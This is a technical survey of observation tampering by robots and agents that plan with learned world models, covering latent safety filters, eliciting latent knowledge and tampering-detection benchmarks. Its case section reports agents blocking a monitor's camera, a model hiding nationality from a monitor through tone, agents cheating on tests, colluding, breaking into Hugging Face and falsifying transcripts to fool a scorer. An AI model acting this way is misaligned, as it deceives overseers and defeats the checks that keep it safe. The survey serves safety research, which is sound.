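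*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes information missing from the observation from information the encoder discards. Two states that give the same observation also give the same latent state, so every safety check computed from that latent state treats them alike. A second encoder can recover information the first discarded, but only if the observation contained it. When a robot drives with its lens covered, a check that must catch nearly every dangerous drive therefore has to refuse the harmless ones too. If the encoder uses past observations, the argument applies to whole histories, so the latent state of a robot that saw a woman before covering its lens can still differ from that of a robot that didn't.

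### Goal-directed data

In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 state variables with an $R^2$ above 0.999, meaning that a linear fit explained more than 99.9% of the variation.

The experiments also included latent states with too few dimensions. In a world with eight state variables, a smaller latent state kept some variables nearly intact and lost the rest, instead of losing a little accuracy on all of them. Which variables it keeps is an open question. A robot's latent state could therefore be accurate in most respects but contain almost no information about people.

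Another test used images of a simulated arm with two joints, whose true state was just two angles. When the angles followed a Gaussian random walk, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When Klindt and colleagues instead used recordings of an arm pursuing goals under a trained policy, the angles explained at most half of the variation in the encoder's output. How well the output predicted the angles depended on the gap between the paired frames. With adjacent frames, a linear fit on the output explained 71% of the variation in the first angle and none in the second. With a gap of eight frames, it explained about 80% and 78%. Planning in this encoder's latent space also produced longer, more curved paths.

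Klindt and colleagues point out that the goal-directed recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. They suggest that a goal-directed policy confines the data to a small region of the possible states, and recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. A simulated arm can easily explore this way, but a delivery robot can't safely move at random among people, so its recordings will tend to contain few of the states that its safety cost is about.

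### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent state to check each action a robot is about to take, and replaces the action if it predicts failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed it in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define by positions and distances, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

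The filter starts from a world model whose encoder combines the new observation with the previous prediction to produce the latent state $z_t$. The world model's transition model then predicts the next latent state for any action. Nakamura and colleagues used a Dreamer-style world model and DINO-WM.

They then train a failure classifier $\ell(z)$ on images labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a negative margin for a failure and a positive margin otherwise.

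The classifier recognises a failure only once it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore needs a safety value that also accounts for what will follow:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{ \ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(\hat{z}')\right] \right\}$$

where $\hat{z}'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$. With a model that makes one definite prediction, $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it does its best to stay safe from now on. A negative value means that it will fail whatever it does. In one simulation, a robot lifted a block from between two others and knocked them over. The classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

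Computing $V$ exactly is impractical for latent states with hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from the encoding of a real observation. In their first simulation, they stopped these runs after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

At run time, the filter compares the value after the proposed action with a threshold $\epsilon$:

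$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{task}}(z_t) & \text{if } V(\hat{z}_{t+1}) > \epsilon \\ \arg\max_a V(\hat{z}_{t+1}(a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line lets the task policy's action through, and the second replaces it with the fallback action, which is the action with the highest predicted safety value.

Nakamura and colleagues note that even with a perfect solution for $V$, the robot only tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if a right turn was the only way to avoid failure. This gap in the model made the filter too cautious, but a gap can also make it classify dangerous states as safe.

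Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, identify a central assumption of the method: that the latent state contains the features that matter for safety. They describe two ways it can fail. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether a failure is happening, as when an ordinary camera films an overheating pan. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible when it happens, but earlier observations don't allow a reliable prediction, as when a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which describes a related filter, explicitly assumes that the observation alone is enough to identify a failure, but a robot that can cover its lens can make that assumption false.

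### The fallback action is the result of a search

When a safety filter blocks an action, its fallback policy optimises for the highest *estimated* safety margin, so it can favour tampering in the same way as a planner with a safety cost.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a person and the threshold is 0.4, the value Nakamura and colleagues used in one of their simulations. If the robot brakes, it stops in time but the person remains close, and the predicted safety value is 0.2. If it turns its camera towards the wall and keeps rolling, the world model predicts the encoding of a blank wall. Say the classifier gives that encoding a margin of 0.9, because its training data included many harmless images of walls. The fallback policy then turns the camera. Since 0.9 is above the threshold, the filter returns control to the task policy, which drives on with the person out of view.

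The minimum in the formula for $V$ limits what the robot can gain by tampering. A predicted failure that shows up at any step stays in the value, even if the robot looks away afterwards. Tampering therefore helps only if the robot loses sight of the danger before the harm becomes visible. It would also gain the robot nothing if the latent state still represented the person and the classifier responded to this.

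Filters differ in how hard they search. Kim and colleagues also use one that predicts the chance of failure several steps ahead and, if it is too high, switches to a backup plan its designers wrote in advance. Nothing optimises this plan at run time, so the search can't find the camera trick there. The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the estimated value high enough. It doesn't maximise this value, but it will turn the camera slightly if that is the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

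How much a fallback policy can affect its own observations depends on where the cameras are. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used one camera outside the robot and another on its wrist. The arm turns the wrist camera whenever it moves, and although it can't turn the outside camera, it could still block that camera's view.

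## Can a learned safety cost tell harm from the appearance of harm?

A latent safety filter recognises failures using a classifier that engineers train on labelled examples. Even if the robot's latent state represents a woman in the corridor, the classifier may have learned to respond to how she looks on camera rather than to the woman herself, depending on what the labels record.

### What the labels record

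Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train their filter on a fixed set of recordings that include an image, an action and a label indicating "visible safety hazards" for each moment. Such labels are reasonable for their test task with a tower of blocks, because a camera facing the tower can show it toppling.

Suppose a delivery robot's engineers record 10,000 drives, all with a clear lens, and someone watches the footage and marks every collision. The rules "the robot hit someone" and "the images show the robot hitting someone" both fit these labels perfectly. A classifier that learned either rule would make no errors on the training drives, or on test drives from the same recordings. Another 100,000 clear drives wouldn't help, because the rules agree on those too. The rules differ only if a collision happens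 out of view or the images show one that didn't happen.

Drives with a covered lens can separate the rules, but the labels determine which one training favours. Say the engineers add 100 covered drives, 40 of which end in a collision. A person with only the footage sees 100 black films and marks them all safe. The rule about images still makes no errors, while the rule about real collisions makes 40, so training favours the wrong one. If the labels come from a bumper sensor or an accident log, the counts are reversed. (Kim and colleagues also trained with an extra sensor in their cooking experiments.)

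A classifier trained on correct labels doesn't need to identify which covered drives went wrong. If its only input is the encoding of a black image, its best estimate is always 40%, which is enough to make the robot take the detour. But that 40% has to be measured on drives like the ones the planner is considering, not on power cuts in an empty building.

Training the classifier on labelled drives with tape on the lens also doesn't determine how it will score a photograph of an empty corridor placed in front of the camera, or any other trick missing from the training data.

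### The diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. A network called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A planner looks for actions whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. Some of these actions keep thieves out. Others let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

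A good predictor may represent the tampering in its internal numbers even though the video doesn't show it. LessWrong's entry *eliciting latent knowledge* describes the problem of training the predictor to report such off-screen events. An obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. A guardrail computed on a learned latent state is a reporter that answers only whether someone will come to harm.

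At least two reporters fit the training answers. The *direct translator* returns what the predictor itself represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out which video the predictor expects and returns what a person would conclude from watching it. For a guardrail on the latent state $z$, they correspond to

$$G_{\text{direct}}(z) = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid z), \qquad G_{\text{human}}(z) = h(\hat{o}(z))$$

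where $\hat{o}(z)$ is the predicted video and $h$ is the risk of harm that a person would infer from it. If people judged every training case correctly, both reporters give the right answers in training. They disagree when the video would fool a person, which is when the guardrail matters most.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the reporters as two ways of mapping the AI's model of the world to a human's. The direct translator maps the hidden variables as well as the observations. The human simulator maps only the observations and infers the rest as a human would. The concern is that a search for any mapping that fits will find the human simulator. ARC considers learning the right mapping the core difficulty.

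This difficulty remains even if the world model has a perfect memory. The robot's latent state could still represent the woman after the lens goes black, but that won't protect her if the guardrail gives the same safety rating as a person who sees only the black video.

### Rewarding sensitivity to hidden facts

ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that compares two possible worlds with identical predicted videos. The diamond is safe in one, while in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both because its answer depends only on the video, whereas the direct translator gives different answers. The proposal is therefore to reward reporters for giving answers that depend on what is actually happening.

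A reporter can pass such a test even if its answers depend on the wrong hidden fact. Suppose 40% of the robot's predicted covered drives end in a collision, and the battery is warm in half of all covered drives. One reporter copies the human simulator on clear drives, where people can check it, and reports harm on covered drives whenever the battery is warm. The direct translator's answers on covered drives carry about 0.97 bits of information that the images don't contain, which is the entropy of a 40% chance. The battery reporter's answers carry a full bit. If the reward measures information, the useless battery reporter scores higher. To rule it out, the designers would have to specify which hidden fact the answers should depend on, which is what they were trying to teach the reporter.

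### When even perfect feedback falls short

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two general results about this kind of training. They call an answer truthful if it is correct. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model $A$, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

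Honest answers can differ from truthful ones when the agent is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

In this setting, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always returns this guess is an *evaluation simulator*. This concept generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be an automatic check. Both theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best policy for their objective however circumstances change.

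If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. The person who marked the 40 collisions safe because the film was black made mistakes of this kind. The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, like the person who labels only clear drives. In that case, if the training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

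The theorem shows that training can go wrong even with perfect feedback, but not how often it does. It also doesn't cover methods that use more than behaviour, such as giving feedback on a network's internal workings. But in one respect the real problem is harder than the one in the proof, which assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That assumption sets aside much of the mapping problem that ARC considers central. Friedl and colleagues formalise the problem but don't offer a solution.

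### Several measurements that should agree

Engineers may have no correct labels for cases of tampering but still have several measurements of the same outcome. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used language models and four text datasets to test whether these measurements are enough to detect tampering.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | The real question |
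|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | Printed shine, hardness and description of the contents | Is the diamond still in the vault? |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | Checks of the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Did it make the money? |
| Text properties | A text and a list of conditions that trigger edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Does the text meet the last condition? |
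| Function correctness | A program with its description and test cases | The test results | Is the program correct? |

In one vault example, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code has changed the other two checks to return a diamond's values. All three measurements are positive, but the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the diamond is there.

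Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The vault training set has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. The detection methods could use the text and the measurements but not the true answers. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

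The simplest baseline trained a model on the trusted examples alone. Another trained it to predict the measurements on all examples, in case it was more confident about the real positives. Most of the other methods took this measurement-predicting model and trained a *probe*, a small linear classifier, on its internal numbers:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* looks for traces of failed attempts. If one sensor reports a diamond and another doesn't, something may have interfered. The probe learns to recognise such inconsistent cases, and may then also recognise successful tampering.
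- *Dirtiness probing* learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the model's internal numbers that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples with what is left.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* instead retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, leaving out untrusted examples with any negative measurement.

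On the vault data, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers. According to its results section they did not, but its summary table and discussion put them near that level. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but fell far short of the almost perfect score of the probe trained on the true answers. The simple baselines failed there, and some methods trained on trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones. On text properties, probing for tampering beat the baselines but still fell well short. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

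The function-correctness models also had trouble predicting the individual measurements, scoring 0.77 on the same kind of 0.5-to-1 scale, compared with 0.97 for the vault. Roger and colleagues also point to a difference in the data. Disagreement among the vault's sensors is strong evidence of tampering, but a program that passes some tests and fails others may just contain an honest mistake, and text properties can give mixed measurements by chance.

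For a robot, this suggests choosing sensors that rarely disagree unless something has interfered with one of them. A bumper that registers a hard knock while the camera shows an empty corridor would be useful evidence of interference. However, the benchmarks don't test the method against a planner. Roger and colleagues created the tampering by hand in fixed datasets, so no AI was searching for actions that would get past the detector.

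### Asking for the answer

Roger and colleagues expected that simply asking a chatbot for the truth would solve at least some of their datasets. They thought this would be unreliable where a model can extract more information than people can, because text written by people contains no examples of answers that required superhuman understanding. The model might instead give the answer people would believe.

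Later models are better at summarising their own beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power is captured by the model's answer to one direct question about a probability. The single answer captured over 90% for the best models, but much less for weak models. This is encouraging for getting readable reports from models. But a human simulator could also give consistent reports, so the result doesn't show that a model would contradict a convincing fake video.

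*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on a range of oversight quality instead of one fixed standard. In deployment, developers would request answers that satisfy an ideal evaluator. A version for the robot could label the same drives from the camera alone, then from the camera and bumper, and then with an accident log added. The training data would show how the verdict changes as the evidence improves, and so would include examples in which appearance and harm differ, which clear-lens recordings lack. Going from the best evaluator in the training data to an ideal one is still an extrapolation, and it could fail for the reason Friedl and colleagues give.

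### Byrnes's criticism of the intrinsic cost

LeCun's intrinsic cost includes a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent, but he doesn't specify how to compute it. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) offers a plausible guess. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as "Is a human in pain right now?" and "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and place it inside the cost module.

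Byrnes argues that this network would have to score situations far outside its training data. The critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost, has the same problem. The agent makes both problems adversarial by searching for low costs. In his example, the agent finds that films of happy people get good scores from the network and starts making its own. It then discovers that certain changes to the image's texture produce abnormally good scores.

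He also imagines an agent that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they praise it. The agent's observations could be accurate in that case, and the fault would lie in what the ratings reward. The homemade film is closer to the covered lens, because it lowers the cost by changing what appears in front of the camera.

One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives latent variables, not raw sensor data. The commenter is right about LeCun's design, and latent variables can hold information beyond the current image.

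Byrnes replied that both problems would remain, although the network that scores human welfare might generalise somewhat better from latent variables. Even this would require correct labels, and he thinks labelling could become much harder, because a latent state may encode how the AI conceptualises a scene in a form people can't read. He imagines someone who feels physically well but is in psychological distress. The right label could depend on which of these the latent state represents, and a person can't tell by looking at the vector.

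Latent safety filters avoid the need to read latent vectors by labelling an image and attaching the label to the latent state that the image produces. But the label still records what was visible, so designers must either label appearances or find a way to interpret latent states. Another commenter recalled a proposal to train separate networks that translate latent states into text, but didn't know how to train them alongside the critic. Such a translator would be a reporter of the kind ARC studies, and it too could learn to describe what a person would believe.

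### A fixed cost and a changing encoder

Byrnes also asked how an immutable cost can work if the latent variables keep changing as the system learns. The same numbers could later represent something else, as in the example from Everitt and colleagues in which two versions of a model swap the order of their probabilities.

A gradual change can have the same effect. Suppose a latent state has two numbers of equal variance, $z_1$ for how close the nearest person is and $z_2$ for how bright the corridor is. The designers fix the guardrail as $G(z) = z_1$. Further training then rotates the encoder's output by an angle $\theta$, so the guardrail now computes

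$$G(z') = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta$$

At 30 degrees, the cost is $0.87\,z_1 - 0.5\,z_2$, so the robot can lower it by choosing a brighter corridor or switching on the lights. At 90 degrees, the cost no longer depends on people, even though the formula for $G$ has stayed the same throughout.

The training loss may not reveal the change. In LeWorldModel, for example, the loss consists of a squared prediction error and a term that treats all directions alike. If the encoder and predictor rotate together, neither term changes. The loss neither opposes nor favours the rotation, so finding out how far real encoders drift would require experiments.

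Designers can prevent drift by freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does and as V-JEPA 2 does in its second stage. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a less strict version, in which the world model learns so slowly that the cost function, the tools for interpreting the model and people's understanding can keep up. He estimated that the higher levels of the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. But a robot with such an encoder would be slow to learn to recognise people it currently misses.

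The engineers could instead keep a set of labelled images, run them through each new encoder and refit the guardrail to the results. This would correct for a rotation like the one above. But the guardrail would no longer be immutable in LeCun's sense, and each refit would use labels that record what someone could see in the images.

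## What have robots and software agents actually been seen to do?

There seems to be no published case of a planner with a learned world model that distorted its own sensing to satisfy a safety cost. The closest is a simulation in which a safety filter kept a vehicle on a hot plate, where its camera couldn't show that it was overheating.

### The vehicle that stayed on the hot plate

The simulation comes from *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the first version of the paper that distinguished estimation gaps from prediction gaps. A small vehicle drives around a flat surface with a hot disc in the middle. It heats on the disc and cools elsewhere, and it fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A thermal camera shows the heat directly. A colour camera shows nothing unusual until the vehicle leaves the disc, when the burn becomes visible.

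Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 drives with random controls and trained two Dreamer-style world models, one on colour images and one on colour and thermal images together. They built a latent safety filter on each, then placed the vehicle, cool and stationary, on the disc. The filter that used both kinds of image accelerated the vehicle off the disc in time. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle where it was, "avoiding seeing failure", while the vehicle overheated. The paper shows this in example runs but doesn't report how often it happened.

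The likely reason is that a vehicle on the disc looks the same to a colour camera whether it is cool or about to burn. Judging from that image, driving off carries some risk of a burnt vehicle coming into view and staying carries none, so a fallback policy that searches for the highest predicted safety margin will stay. Better labels wouldn't have helped, because the labels were already correctly based on the vehicle's true heat, which the colour images mostly didn't show. The model's overall test results also gave little warning, because only 1.3% of the test states were dangerous ones it misclassified as safe.

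This only partly resembles observation tampering. The filter chose to stay only because its images didn't show the overheating; with thermal images, which did, it chose to leave. In that respect the vehicle is like the robot with tape on its lens. But the vehicle did nothing to its camera, and it had little knowledge to give up, since its images barely registered heat in the first place. There is no sign that the filter predicted the overheating and then picked the action that would hide it. The failure came from missing information, as did those in the two experiments that Kim and colleagues ran on real hardware.

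### Heating wax

In the first hardware task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter has to lift the pan before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues trained their world models on 180 trajectories in which a person steered the arm up and down. They counted a failure whenever the wax's average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75. (The first version of the paper equates this with 77 °C, although it gives the thermal camera's range as 57 to 72 °C.)

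During the trials, a simple controller held the pan still, so any lift had to come from the filter. Each filter had 20 trials.

| Images the world model receives | Images it learns to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Average brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 0.587 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.695 |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.522 |

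The colour-only filter left the pan on the plate 85% of the time. Even with only twenty trials, the gap is too wide to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for its lift rate is 4% to 39%, compared with 80% to 100% for the other two. On average the filter intervened below the failure threshold, so late intervention doesn't explain the result. It usually intervened without lifting the pan. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how.

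The arm could not rotate, so it could not point a camera elsewhere. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a filter would do so if it could.

To predict such failures before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The measure is 0 if the image reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute exactly, so they estimate it with the prediction error (the cross-entropy) of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output. This error can only overstate the uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the measure.

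Colour images of the wax scored 0.221 and thermal images 0.801. The measure separates the two much more clearly than plain classification accuracy, which was 87% for colour and 97% for thermal and makes the colour camera look almost good enough. The evidence for the measure on hardware is thin, with 40 held-out trajectories, of which only four were for the final evaluation. The scores also describe only the recordings, not what the robot may do later. If the lens is covered, every image is the same and the true value is 0, however well the camera scored with a clear lens.

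The last row of the table shows the first mitigation. The world model receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the thermal ones during training, so the robot doesn't need a thermal camera in use. This training can't add temperature information to a colour image, and the measure stayed low, at 0.15. But the model learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, and its filter lifted the pan in every trial. The filter was cautious at the wrong moments, intervening earlier than the one with a thermal camera and at much more variable temperatures, because it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was.

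### Pouring rice

The second task uses the opaque bottle, which may be full of rice or empty. A touch sensor in the gripper helps distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues trained world models with and without the touch sensor on 650 trajectories, then had a policy trained by imitation tilt a full bottle 50 times. For more than half of the short action sequences that led to a spill, the colour-only model rated a spill as unlikely.

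The problem did not show up in overall accuracy here either. In general tests, the colour-only model misclassified a dangerous outcome as safe in 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.4% for the model with touch.

The second mitigation adjusts the threshold at which the filter intervenes, without changing the world model. Kim and colleagues used the 50 spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spilling actions. With the touch model, the filter could allow any pour with a predicted risk below 24%. With the colour-only model, it had to stop every pour with a predicted risk of 2% or more, because that model had predicted risks that low for some real spills.

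Both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which can't spill, the filter with touch blocked 40% of pours and the colour-only filter blocked 82%. So the colour-only filter was about as safe, but it blocked about twice as many harmless pours.

The 12% figure is based on the assumption that future spills will resemble the 50 recorded ones. That is reasonable when a fixed policy proposes actions without regard to the threshold. A planner that searched for pours with low predicted risk would break the assumption, because it would tend to pick pours whose spills the model misses.

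### Planners that exploit their own world models

Planners do find such errors in practice. In one task from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, the agent must go through a door from one room to another. With DINO-WM, the success rate fell from 56% after 11 rounds of search to 39% after 30. In one run, the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. This was partly because some recorded positions in the training data disagreed with the images.

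The model's predicted cost was not a usable warning of failure, scoring 0.51 at telling plans that failed from plans that worked, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data removed only some of the bad plans. Others combined ordinary actions in a way that the model predicted wrongly.

The planners exploited the model's errors even though nobody had designed the tasks to encourage it. But they were minimising the distance to a goal, with no safety cost, and their cameras stayed accurate.

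### Toy worlds with a way to cheat

Simple agents corrupt their own observations when designers give them an easy way to do it. In one test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent's task is to water tomatoes. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to modify what they observed instead of watering. They earned a high reward but did badly on a separate, hidden performance score. Neither algorithm plans with a world model, and the agents were pursuing a reward, so these results confirm the logic of the delusion box but provide little evidence about guardrails.

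In Camera Dropbox, a later toy world from *MONA* (2025), an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole. It would take about 100 extra steps to cancel out the second box's reward, and episodes last at most 50, so the agent earns more by blocking the camera.

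The agents in the main experiment computed the best policy from an exact table of the world. Those that optimised only one step ahead, guided by an overseer's approval of each step, pushed in one box and stopped, while those that optimised over a longer horizon blocked the camera. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that 91.5% of runs ended in cheating under ordinary training and none under the one-step method.

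Here the agent clearly chooses to block a camera because it gains from doing so. But the camera belongs to the monitor, and the agent still sees the whole grid accurately, so it loses nothing it needs.

### Fooling somebody else

The best-known example with a robot dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and his co-authors trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. Training had reinforced movements that people rated highly, and here too, nothing suggests that the robot compared plans or predicted what the evaluator would believe.

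Language models can also hide a violation from a monitor. In another experiment from *MONA*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so using it raised the reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, but the decisions still depended on nationality. The model had learned to signal it through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others.

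The safety cost in this experiment appears to stay near zero while the harm goes ahead. This shows that a model can satisfy a monitor without obeying the rule, but not that the penalty caused it to do so. The researchers once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden route. They suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

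More recent cases involve agents that work on software tasks for hours. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. It also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% chance of success. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust, and cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

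A larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

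The agents also tried to falsify the transcripts of their own work because they believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get past.

These agents had an incentive to give the scorer a false record while keeping an accurate one for themselves. In the covered-camera example, tape on the lens raises the chance of a collision from 30% to 40%. A robot that corrupted only the images going to an outside monitor would satisfy the monitor and keep the risk at 30%. So corrupting what a scorer sees is less harmful to the agent than corrupting its own perception, and the agent would still gain from fooling the scorer if its own beliefs were more accurate.

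One detail of the July incident does resemble an agent managing its own observations. Some agents had obtained the answer to their task illegitimately, and they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent whose transcript contained it. METR reports that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to the newcomers' own task. Like the robot under a 5% limit on believed risk, a newcomer was better off not seeing information that it couldn't ignore afterwards. But the agents were trying to keep the answer out of transcripts, not to keep a belief low.

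### Why is there no direct case?

None of these cases combines a learned world model, a safety cost and an action that corrupts the agent's own perception.

| Case | Learned world model | Safety cost | What went wrong with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on the hot plate | Yes | Yes | Its camera couldn't show the heat |
| Wax and rice | Yes | Yes | The colour camera lacked information |
| Plans that exploit model errors | Yes | No | Nothing, the images were accurate |
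| Tomato watering | No | No | The agent altered its own observations |
| Camera Dropbox | No | No | The agent blocked the monitor's camera |
| Robot hand | No | No | The hand misled the human evaluator |
| Loan applications | No | A monitor's penalty | The monitor missed a hidden signal |
| Hugging Face incident | No | No | Agents tried to fool a scorer |

Short planning horizons may be part of the reason. The DINO-WM and LeWorldModel planners described above plan 25 actions ahead, and imagined runs in the wax task stop after 16 steps, or about five seconds. That is too short for tampering that needs preparation. In Camera Dropbox, the cheating appeared only once the agents optimised over enough steps. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also links exploitation to horizon length, in theory. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that would do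 better in the real world. It proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from, but derives a "safe horizon" within which a weaker form of exploitation can be avoided. Short horizons can't be the whole explanation, though, because turning a camera away takes only a moment.

The training data probably matter more. In the wax task, the data came from people steering the arm, who had no reason to block its cameras. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which studies how to correct a safety filter when its world model is wrong, trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories in a simulator, including 1,286 failures. Dangerous outcomes were therefore well represented, but a script for a failed task need not include any attempt to hide the failure. A world model trained without examples of a covered lens has no sound basis for predicting the effect of covering one. The hot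 plate result fits this explanation, because the evasive action there was merely to stay put, and the random recordings included drives that began on the disc.

Many experiments also rule out tampering by design. An arm that moves only up and down can't turn its wrist to alter its observations, and a planner whose only cost is the distance to a goal image has no safety cost to lower by hiding harm. Robots that combine a learned world model with a safety cost appear to be rare outside laboratories, although nobody seems to have counted them.

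Such behaviour may also have occurred without anyone noticing. Kim and colleagues knew that their vehicle was overheating because the simulator recorded its true heat. An engineer with only the colour images would have seen a vehicle standing still and unburnt, and would have marked the run as safe. A test can reveal tampering only if it records the harm in a way the robot can't affect.

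## Which designs take the gain away, and what do they cost?

The robot in the covered-camera example covers its lens because its planner assigns no cost to a black image. Designers can remove that gain by assigning a cost to the missing view, giving the cost function more information, forbidding the action, or preventing the robot from influencing the score. Each change still leaves some way to obtain the gain, and most make the robot slower or stop it more often.

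### Counting the unknown as unsafe

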